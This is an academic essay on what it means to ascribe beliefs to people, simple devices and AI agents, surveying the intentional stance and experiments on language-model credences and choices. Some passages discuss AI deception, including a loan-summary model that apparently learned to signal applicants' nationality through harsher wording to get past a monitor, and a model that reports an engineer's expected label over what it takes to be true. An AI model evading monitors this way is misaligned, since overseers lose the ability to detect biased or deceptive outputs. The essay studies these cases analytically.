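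Charity is a rule for choosing between interpretations that fit the observations of Ines equally well. Applying it requires some idea of what she ought to believe or want, so it is harder to use with unfamiliar agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can work out an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of its drives, but it is unclear what drives, if any, language models have.

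Even with charity, more than one interpretation may survive. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett thinks they can differ more seriously. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella, and their interpretations mostly agree. Each correctly predicts some choices that the other gets wrong. Each treats their own failures as noise and can find nothing in them that would improve their interpretation. According to Dennett, both patterns may be real, and there may be no further fact about which one gives Ella's true beliefs. Lewis was more optimistic, and held that if our requirements allowed two perfect but conflicting interpretations, that would show we had not yet found all the requirements.

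### What the stance says about Ines

The intentional stance supports much of the agentic notion. Anyone who takes it uses conduct to ascribe beliefs, always together with desires, and so must consider the stakes. Stakes also affect what people learn. Ines could lose nearly everything in a flood, so we should expect her to know the water level and where the sirens are, while Bruno, who has little in the valley, may know neither.

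But in taking the intentional stance, we can ascribe a low credence and a large stake as easily as an outright belief. If we say Ines believes the dam will fail, we can explain her move, but we have to treat her small bets and her plans for next summer as exceptions. A credence of 0.1 that the dam will fail, with a loss of 1000 if it does, explains the move, the bets and the plans.

The first interpretation is good enough for someone who only wants to know where to deliver Ines's post. It describes a simple pattern with a lot of noise, and Dennett allows that people with different purposes can reasonably prefer different patterns. But he defines what someone really believes by the most predictive interpretation, which for Ines is the second. The intentional stance therefore supports the agentic notion in considering conduct and stakes together, but not in counting a small credence as a belief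 because the stakes are high.

### A mathematical version

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical account of what it means to interpret a device as having a goal and beliefs. It starts with the device's policy, which specifies how likely the device is to take each action after any sequence of inputs. A full policy contains far more than anyone could observe in practice.

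An interpretation is an imaginary world, called a teleo-environment, that receives the device's actions and sends back sensory inputs. It also has a success signal, which the device can't necessarily detect. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would have a higher chance than the device's of achieving success at least once in that world. The imaginary world represents what the device believes its surroundings are like, and the success signal represents what it wants. The device's real surroundings don't affect whether an interpretation is permissible, so its beliefs can be thoroughly false.

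On this definition, every device has a goal and beliefs, because we can always imagine a world in which success is equally likely whatever the device does. In that world, every policy is as good as any other.

We might therefore ask for a world in which the device's policy is the *only* best one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that such a world exists exactly when the device never acts at random. Suppose a device turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Its chance of success is the weighted average of its chances if it always turned left and if it always turned right. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so one of those two policies does at least as well as the random one.

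For a device that doesn't act at random, we can imagine a world in which any departure from its policy lowers its chance of success. Suppose that each step that follows the policy has a 1/2 chance of bringing success, that a single departure rules out any later success, and that any input might come at any time. A device that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while one that first departs from it at the fourth step has a 7/8 chance.

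So a goal and a set of beliefs can determine exactly what a device will do, but more than one such combination always fits its behaviour. Savage's theorem also allows rival descriptions, but these are related by simple rescalings, whereas the worlds that fit a given device may be completely unlike each other.

McGregor and colleagues also consider agents with limited abilities, comparing a device only with others that have the same limits. Acting at random can then be the only best policy. Suppose a driver must take the second motorway exit to get home but can't remember whether they have passed the first. If they always turn off, they take the first exit, and if they never do, they miss both. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit gives them a 1/4 chance of getting home, which is the best they can do.

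Their most relevant result for the agentic notion concerns how beliefs change over time. Suppose a lost hiker has texted for help, and the message had a 0.9 chance of getting through. The hiker can't tell whether it did, and cares only about being rescued. If it got through, rescuers will come whatever the hiker does, so the hiker should act as if it failed, perhaps by lighting a fire.

We can describe the hiker as 0.9 confident that the message got through but with nothing more to gain if it did, or as certain that it failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a device starts out acting optimally, both kinds of description remain permissible as it receives new inputs. They call updating the second kind of description value-laden filtering, because it assumes that the device has not yet succeeded, even if it probably has.

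The mathematics is consistent with both the kind of ascription that the agentic notion recommends for Ines and the more cautious one. We could decide between them only by offering a side bet, with a prize that the hiker wanted besides rescue.

### Beliefs for thermostats and lecterns

The most common objection to the intentional stance is that it lets us ascribe beliefs to too many things. Dennett himself applies it to clams, apple trees and even lightning. He also considers treating a lectern as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is.

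He replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit, so they don't help us predict anything new. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) turns this into the condition that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The imaginary world that punishes every departure from a policy fails this test because we can't describe that world without first describing the policy, so it gives us no new predictions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to prefer more useful interpretations to less useful ones.

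*Agents and Devices* (2018) proposes to compare how simply a system can be described in terms of its mechanism and in terms of its goals. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

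Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone can't identify a person's true goals. But their proof concerns explanations that reproduce everything an agent would do, including its mistakes. Dennett lets an interpreter ignore some behaviour as noise, so "she wants to be safe but sometimes misjudges things" can be a good description even if it doesn't say when she misjudges them. This helps with prediction, but Ella's case shows that interpreters may still disagree about which actions are mistakes.

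Jonathan Bennett suggests a different test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. Describing them all as attempts to get food shows what they have in common. A thermostat's behaviour has no such variety, because one simple mechanism explains all of it.

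Dennett agrees that thermostats and people differ greatly, but thinks the difference is one of degree. If we connected a thermostat to different equipment, it could control the amount of water in a tank instead, so it hardly has beliefs about heat in particular. Suppose we let it see people shivering, teach it that Winnipeg is cold in December and have it buy its own fuel. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and the more reason we have to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of the room it heats.

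That is a good answer to the objection that the theory treats lecterns and people alike. But it still implies that a simple thermostat has a belief of sorts, which many people will reject.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one be intelligent, because of how they process information. His best-known example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. The machine would seem as intelligent as a person, but its programmers did all the thinking. It could talk sensibly about whether a dam will fail without having considered the matter.

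Nobody could build Block's machine. If there were 1000 things to type at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 1000^20, or 10^60, sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Dennett observes in another context that small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, and that the brain has somehow solved this problem while staying compact and fast. Anything of a reasonable size that could talk as well as the machine would have to produce its answers in some other way. So the example hardly weakens the claim that conduct is evidence of belief.

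The constitution claim faces a more serious problem, because a definition of belief should also be correct about machines that are merely possible. A defender could point out that the list was complete before the conversation began, so if the dam failed this afternoon, the machine would not detect it. But a longer list could also cover every possible input from cameras and microphones. The defender must then say either that the machine has beliefs or that belief requires something more than the right behaviour. The second option seems better, and it doesn't require sentences in the head. Lewis's account, for example, requires inner states that interact as beliefs and desires do, which a list of ready-made replies does not provide.

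### Useful to whom?

Another objection is that usefulness depends on the observer. Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's version, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. The Martians don't need to ascribe beliefs to us, so it may seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something even if they could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares. They would not understand what had happened unless they saw that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but not how well it works. Astrology also has many believers, but Dennett remarks that no one has got rich by betting on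 its patterns, though people have by selling them.

This shows that the patterns exist, but critics can still doubt that they are beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, this is good evidence that they really are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that the usefulness shows at most that they behave as if they were.

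*Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers a stricter test, based on how hard it is to translate the physical system into the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the translation. With a long enough codebook, we could read a game of chess into the molecules of a brick wall, but only because the codebook itself would contain the game.

### Will the pattern continue?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on jbkjr's online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). The essay argues that being an agent just means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Shah mostly agreed that this explains the human concept of an agent. But he noted that people who worry that AI could cause human extinction predict that a system will do something new once deployed, because it has the wrong goal. If a system's having a goal only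 means that its behaviour has fitted that goal so far, Shah asked, why expect the fit to continue in circumstances nobody has observed? He thought the answer had to come from something else, such as how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce.

For years we might predict a thermostat's behaviour equally well by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees or that it wants its sensor to be at 20 degrees. Then someone leaves an ice pack on the sensor, and the thermostat heats the room to 35. Its past behaviour gave us no reason to prefer the second description, but we could have found one by looking at the wiring.

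jbkjr replied that we can require an interpretation to work in new circumstances as well. To find one that does, we would need further assumptions about what causes the behaviour, but the intentional stance would still tell us what we mean by an agent. This is a fair defence of the definition. What a thermostat would do with ice on its sensor is part of its pattern of behaviour, even if nobody ever puts any there. But it accepts Shah's point about evidence, since an observer who has seen only part of the pattern needs some reason to think that the rest will be similar.

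With people, we usually have one. Dennett says the stance works on human beings because evolution has designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. We have also seen many other people face dangers that were new to them. If Ines hears tomorrow that a second dam further up the valley has cracked, we can be fairly sure she will take it seriously, although we have never seen her receive such news.

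## What it would take for an artificial agent to believe something

People know less about artificial agents than about each other. They often can't say what an artificial agent wants, and they may never have seen anything like it face a new situation. Some researchers have therefore looked for a definition of belief that they can test experimentally on any system. Francis Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates it, an agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true and would act differently if it observed that p is false.

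Write a for what the agent does, a(p) for what it would do after observing p, and a(not-p) for what it would do after observing that p is false. The agent believes p when

a = a(p) and a ≠ a(not-p).

This is almost the agentic notion, except that it uses observation instead of certainty. An experimenter can test it by changing the agent's inputs and watching what it does. If a(p) and a(not-p) are the same, we can't tell from the agent's behaviour what it believes about p. No agent can believe both p and not-p, because a would then have to equal a(p) and also differ from it.

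### A backup before an update

Suppose a software agent must decide whether to back up a database before installing an update. Making a backup reduces its utility by 1, and installing a faulty update without a backup reduces it by L. The agent would skip the backup if it had observed that the update was safe, and make one if it had observed a fault. It has observed neither, but has a credence of 0.99 that the update is safe. Skipping the backup has an expected utility of −0.01 × L and making it has a utility of −1, so the agent skips it whenever L is below 100.

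If the database holds only test data and L is 50, the agent skips the backup, so it believes that the update is safe. If the database holds a hospital's records and L is 10,000, the agent makes the backup, just as it would after observing a fault. On this definition, it then believes that the update is faulty, although its credence in a fault is only 0.01. Ines is in the same position when she moves uphill.

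The result changes if the agent can test the update on a copy, at a loss of 0.1 units, and find out for certain whether it is faulty. It would then need the backup only if it found a fault, so testing has an expected utility of −0.1 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.11. The agent tests the update before it touches the hospital's records. It would not have done so if it had already observed that the update was safe, or that it was faulty, so it now believes neither. That is a sensible description of an agent that is still checking, but it is hard to accept that the agent believed in a fault before merely because nobody had given it a test to run.

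Like the agentic notion, the definition also has trouble with agents that are indifferent to one outcome. Suppose the designers give the agent the same reward with or without a backup whenever the update is faulty. Like the robot at the concert venue, it will then skip the backup even if it thinks a fault is almost certain. If it would also skip the backup after observing a fault, the definition ascribes no belief to it. But a tiny reward for having a backup when the update is faulty would make the agent count as believing that the update is safe.

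### Deceiving someone with a sincere answer

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* uses this definition of belief to define deception. One agent deceives another about p if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes p, and the deceiver does not believe p. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, it would have had no reason to prefer the action it took. This definition of deception includes deceiving by true statements or by omission, but excludes misleading someone by accident.

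High stakes can make this definition give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent tells the hospital's manager that the update is safe, in order to get it approved, and then makes a backup. The update turns out to be faulty. The agent was 0.99 confident that the update was safe, but on this definition it did not believe so, because it made the backup, and it therefore deceived the manager. We would not say that an engineer who gave the same assurance and backed up the records as a precaution had deceived the manager.

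A defender could reply that one decision is weak evidence, as with Ines's small bet, and that researchers should test the agent over many decisions with different stakes. But those tests would mostly measure the agent's credence, and someone would still have to say how high that credence must be for the agent to believe something.

### Belief as the agent's own model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty in a way that leaves stakes out. They represent an agent's beliefs as a model of what causes what in its surroundings, and how probable each thing is. An honest answer is the agent's best guess. If the question is about Y, the answer y is honest when

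Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible answer y′, where Pr is the agent's own probability. The updating agent's honest answer is therefore "safe", whatever it stands to lose and whether or not it makes a backup.

A best guess can be a very weak belief, such as the football fan's belief that Liverpool would win. Friedl and colleagues point out that a question about Y could also be a request for a credence, in which case the definition of honesty would have to change.

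Honest answers can also be false. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Another referee wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. Both are honest because they report what they think is most likely.

It is harder to find out what the agent's model contains. Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that, in a wide class of environments, an agent that adapts perfectly to every change must have learned an accurate model of what causes what. But their proof takes the agent's goal as given, and training may not determine the goal.

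Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, an agent that aims to say what is true will give the same answers during training as one that aims to predict the engineer's label. They will differ only when they meet code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The truthful agent will call that code incorrect, while the other will call it correct, even if its own model implies that the code is almost certainly flawed.

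They prove that this can happen even if the training feedback is perfect. It requires only that the engineer would make mistakes on some cases outside training, and that the training method does not favour one fully capable agent over another. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will predict the engineer.

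An agent chooses its answers as it chooses its other actions, so we can infer its beliefs from them only if we know what it is trying to achieve by answering. Friedl and colleagues avoid the oddities of the backup example by locating beliefs inside the agent, but researchers then need a way to examine the agent's internal states.

### Do language models have beliefs?

Most of the current debate is about large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in ascribing beliefs to them. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they hold that ChatGPT can know, believe, desire and wonder about things, and is a cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from its observable behaviour, such as answering questions. Answering a question normally requires knowledge, and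 knowledge requires belief, so they conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs.

This argument depends on its first step, the claim that ChatGPT answers questions. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list, also appears to answer questions, and few people would say it knows anything. A sceptic can accept that ChatGPT produces text that serves as an answer but deny that it answers in the sense that requires knowledge. Cappelen and Dever need a reason to group ChatGPT with people rather than with Block's machine.

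Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are interpretationists. Much as Dennett does, they judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by how well ascribing them predicts its behaviour. They propose that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals its instructions give it. These few desires predict a great deal of its behaviour. For example, if a user in a wheelchair asks for the way to the station, we can expect the chatbot to give a route without stairs, even if we know nothing about the model's billions of internal numbers.

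DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this approach ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that dispositionalists face a demanding test. They have to check whether everything a system is disposed to do fits a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The paper applies this test to language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and goals. One such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Because an agent like this can do more than talk about a party, there is more behaviour to compare with the beliefs ascribed to it.

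#### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a way to discuss the subject without settling this dispute. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way. The only difference, as Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, is that Chalmers is stipulating what a new word means, not offering a theory of belief. The new word lets Congdon say that Claude, Anthropic's language model, quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare, without saying whether it believes anything in the way people do.

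The term "quasi-belief" is useful because researchers can compare what different models quasi-believe while philosophers continue to argue about real belief. It doesn't make the comparison any easier, though, because if two incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit a model's behaviour equally well, so do the corresponding sets of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, use a narrower test based on a model's answers. A model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also agree that blackbirds have wings. If it does this consistently, they are willing to say that it exhibits coherent beliefs. They acknowledge that answers to questions are a narrow sample of behaviour, and that a model might be less consistent elsewhere. Schwitzgebel's Daniel would also pass such a test on equal respect,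 since what he says about it is consistent.

#### Looking inside

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein instead ask what an internal representation would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four standards:

- Accuracy: it should mostly distinguish true claims from false ones, on subjects the model knows about.
- Coherence: it should not mark both a claim and its negation as true.
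- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model should draw on it in producing its output.

Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that represents the claim that Australians are unsuccessful. The system might believe the claim, want it to be true, give it some probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. The content would be the same each time, so a researcher could identify the attitude only from the role the content plays in the system. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model therefore also have to consider what the model does with them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

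#### The sceptics

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns against using words like "knows" and "believes" for language models. The better they imitate human language, the more tempting it is to see them as more human than they are. Shanahan recommends that people keep reminding themselves how these systems work, which for a bare language model means only predicting what text is likely to come next. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further and argues that language models cannot have the right kinds of intentions for their words to mean anything, though people can still learn things from their outputs.

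Describing a system's mechanism can't by itself settle whether the system has beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* quotes Dennett's remark that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If that doesn't rule out beliefs in people, predicting the next word need not rule them out in a language model. Shanahan's warning is more convincing as advice about what to infer from a system's words. When a friend says "I've checked the door", we assume many other things, such as that the friend went to the door, but the same words from a chatbot may not justify any of those assumptions.

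This matters more now that language models operate as agents. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files, and the company says the agent believed they were duplicates. That could be an excuse, and it doesn't make the company any less responsible, but engineers can test whether it's true. The explanation is wrong if the agent would have deleted the files even after seeing that they were the only copies. I think this is a good reason to keep using the word "believe" for agents, provided that people are willing to run such tests.

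### When a prompt changes the belief

The tests are harder to run on language models than on people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses building a tool to detect strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To check whether it works, researchers need examples they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. They can't label the examples without deciding what the model believes and wants.

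Misleading behaviour is not enough to show that an agent wants others to believe something false. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would act differently if they expected the other players to react differently.

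An AI model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided who got a loan. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get information past the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly, and its summaries could be the same in both cases.

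Researchers can try to find out by changing what the model believes, for instance by telling it that nobody is monitoring the summaries. If it then mentions nationality openly, it was probably taking the monitor into account. But if nothing changes, it may have been acting from habit, or it may not have believed what they told it.

Prompts can also change a model's beliefs when researchers don't intend them to. Suppose a model says that a bridge is open, but says that it is closed when the prompt includes a false notice about repairs. A researcher who compared the two answers might conclude that the model was lying about the closure, when it may have believed the notice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives this as a general reason why a model may be honest even when it contradicts what it said in another context.

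### Role-play

A prompt can also ask a model to play a role, and researchers who want examples of deception often put models in fictional scenarios that encourage it. The model may then be trying to deceive someone, or it may only be following an instruction to act like a deceiver.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two people playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at Cadenza the Bard whenever he speaks out of turn. To explain Roberta's behaviour, we ascribe to her a desire to keep the game going and beliefs about how the Queen behaves, but not the Queen's opinions. We can tell Roberta from the Queen because Roberta also has a life outside the game. It is less clear whether a language model has anything comparable.

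Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for belief inside the models. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including ten historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that he or she would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They set its scale so that false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1.

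When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of their two main models, to be one of these characters, it claimed to be that character every time, but its internal representation of what was true changed little. They also trained models to take on a character, either with 300 examples of how the character would answer questions or with a fuller method that includes a written account of the character's worldview. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways.

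They measured how far each kind of training moved the probe's score for false statements. They also inserted a false claim as the model's own answer, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked if it was sure. Finally, they asked it further questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
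| Examples of a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on examples produced a model that talked like the character but usually gave up the character's opinions when challenged. The fuller training is harder to classify. Judged by the model's conduct, it instilled the claims about as firmly as emergent misalignment did, but judged by the probe, it moved the model less than half as far. The comparison is inexact because the misaligned models faced different statements, including denials of historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may detect something merely related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

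Their results count against inferring a model's beliefs from what it says in character, but they don't show that one set of beliefs underlies all its characters. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which a model's internal marker of true and false also depended on the character it was playing.

Training a model to say certain things can also change its related attitudes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) draws on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that people's reactions stem from core beliefs about themselves, such as being worthless or unlovable. Ten models were trained only on brief reactions that would stem from one such belief. On a questionnaire, they chose that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often at every level the training had not covered. A general shift towards gloom did not explain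 this. The pattern resembles the one Beck described in people, but it concerns how the models answer questions.

### Which entity has the belief?

Even if we agree that a chatbot believes something, it isn't obvious what has the belief. It could be the model, which is the set of numbers that training produces, but one model takes part in a vast number of conversations at once and behaves very differently across them. It could be a piece of hardware, but a single machine may process many conversations, and one conversation may move between machines in New York, Texas and California.

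Beckmann and Butlin think a better candidate is the *virtual instance*, the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. They argue mainly that an instance carries more than the text from one word to the next. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it had a representation of the word "rabbit" active before it began the line. The model stores the results of its earlier processing and uses them for each later word, so the plan persists until the line is finished.

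Some services switch between models during a conversation. The new model receives the text but can't use the old one's stored results, so it might finish a line differently than the old model would have. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation contains two minds in succession. Chalmers prefers to say that a single entity, which he calls a thread, continues through the switch. In support of Chalmers, both models will avoid recommending nuts if a user has told the chatbot that she is allergic to them. But beliefs and plans that never appeared in the text may disappear, which supports Beckmann and Butlin's view.

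The character in a conversation can also change while the model stays the same. Users sometimes coax a chatbot into presenting itself as a conscious being, which Chalmers calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which this had happened and shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier turns about 15% towards its usual assistant character, without changing the text. They then asked the model who it was ten times with each version of the stored results. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original version and a language model every time with the altered one. They describe this result as preliminary, but it suggests that the character persists partly through the model's stored processing and not only through the text.

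If Aura and the assistant have different beliefs and values, perhaps they are different believers. Beckmann and Butlin call this the instance-persona view, on which one mind ends and another begins when the character changes. This makes each mind more coherent, but it also means that the new mind starts with full access to what the old one learned. They compare the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. Most of us would say that he was the same person with a changed character, although people said he was no longer Gage.

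On Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view, every appearance of the persona Aura in a given model belongs to one mind. This fits how a user might react if she lost her account and coaxed Aura back in a new one. But separate conversations share no memories, so if two users credibly tell Aura opposite things about a recent event, the same mind will believe both. They reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect, since a person who changes their mind can usually remember what they thought before.

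The definitions leave open whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation, and the answer may well differ between beliefs. The definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* depends on what an agent would do if it observed p. When a user tells a chatbot something, the information affects only that conversation, so a belief about what the user has just said belongs to the conversation. A fact that the model learned in training can guide what it does in any conversation, so it makes more sense to ascribe a belief in that fact to the model, at least if its characters agree about it.

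Suppose Ines tells a chatbot that the dam above her valley has cracked, and it advises her to leave at once. At the same moment, Bruno asks the same model about walks below the dam, and it recommends one. The instance of the model talking to Ines may believe that the dam is in danger, but the model as a whole does not.

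## What experiments show about language models' confidence and choices

If a language model has a credence, that credence should show in both what the model says and what it does. A model that says a patient has a 0.6 chance of being ill should also accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, because the bet's expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. Researchers can check this more thoroughly with a model than with Ines, because they can ask the model about the same patient many times in separate conversations, so that no answer influences the next.

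### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number per case could predict all of a model's answers about that case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: the model reads a short profile of a patient from a US health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
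- Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly belong to the werewolves: the model reads a transcript and considers whether a particular player is one of them.
- Social science: the model reads about an experiment and considers whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, and two asked for a rougher judgement, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

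Smolin and Wilder stated the stakes in twelve of those decisions, using three matched prompts for each value of r (2, 4, 9 and 19). In the first, they offered a bet that won r points if the patient had kidney disease and lost 1 if not. In the second, they described failing to screen a patient with the disease as r times as bad as screening a patient without it. In the third, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 1/(r + 1). All three prompts call for the same choice at a given r, because under Friedman's rule for risky options the first two also require a credence of at least 1/(r + 1). The table shows what a model with a credence of 0.12 should do.

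| r | Credence needed | Value of the bet at 0.12 | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | −0.64 | decline, don't screen |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.40 | decline, don't screen |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | accept, screen |
| 19 | 0.05 | 1.40 | accept, screen |

On the agentic notion, a model that chose this way would believe that the patient was ill when r was 9 and healthy when r was 4. A credence of 0.12 accounts for all twelve choices.

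To look for such a number, Smolin and Wilder supposed that each case had a hidden value z between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a "yes" to a given decision prompt depended on it in this way:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z).

The logit of a probability z is the logarithm of its odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) is −α/β, and a larger β makes its choices change more sharply around that point. If α is 6.6 and β is 3, for example, that point is at a z of about 0.1. The model then says yes about 92% of the time when z is 0.2 and 10% of the time when z is 0.05. If α is 2.2 and β is 1, the point is the same, but the model says yes about 69% of the time when z is 0.2 and 32% of the time when z is 0.05.

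Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from about four-fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they estimated z from the probability questions alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a measure called concordance), compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible formula, made almost no difference.

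In a stricter test, the researchers built the instructed threshold into the formula and predicted kinds of decisions they had not used to fit it. For instance, they might fit the formula to the thresholds and error costs and then predict the bets, or fit it in two domains and predict choices in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models. This is good evidence that ascribing credences to these models is useful in Dennett's sense, because the credences help predict choices the observer has not seen. It also favours describing a model by a credence and its stakes, as with Ines, over ascribing a new belief whenever the stakes change.

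For the best models, an observer doesn't need all 16 answers, because the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the above-chance concordance that the other answers together provided. The stated probability was a poorer guide to the weaker models. These models also treated equivalent stakes differently, often needing a higher credence to say yes when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

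The hidden number also varied between runs of the same model. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning. So part of a model's credence seems to be specific to the conversation, as with the chatbot that advised Ines and Bruno.

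### When confidence and action come apart

Other experiments found much less agreement between confidence and action. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. They began with a fair coin in a betting market that gave heads a probability of 0.25. A dollar on heads would return $4 half the time, so a model would maximise its expected winnings by betting its whole $100 on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this and three variants exactly right, and only Gemma ever bet on the wrong side.

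The same models then bet on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, for which they had to supply their own probabilities. The questions had opened after the models' training data ended, and the prompt stressed that the bets should match the model's beliefs. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more than half the time.

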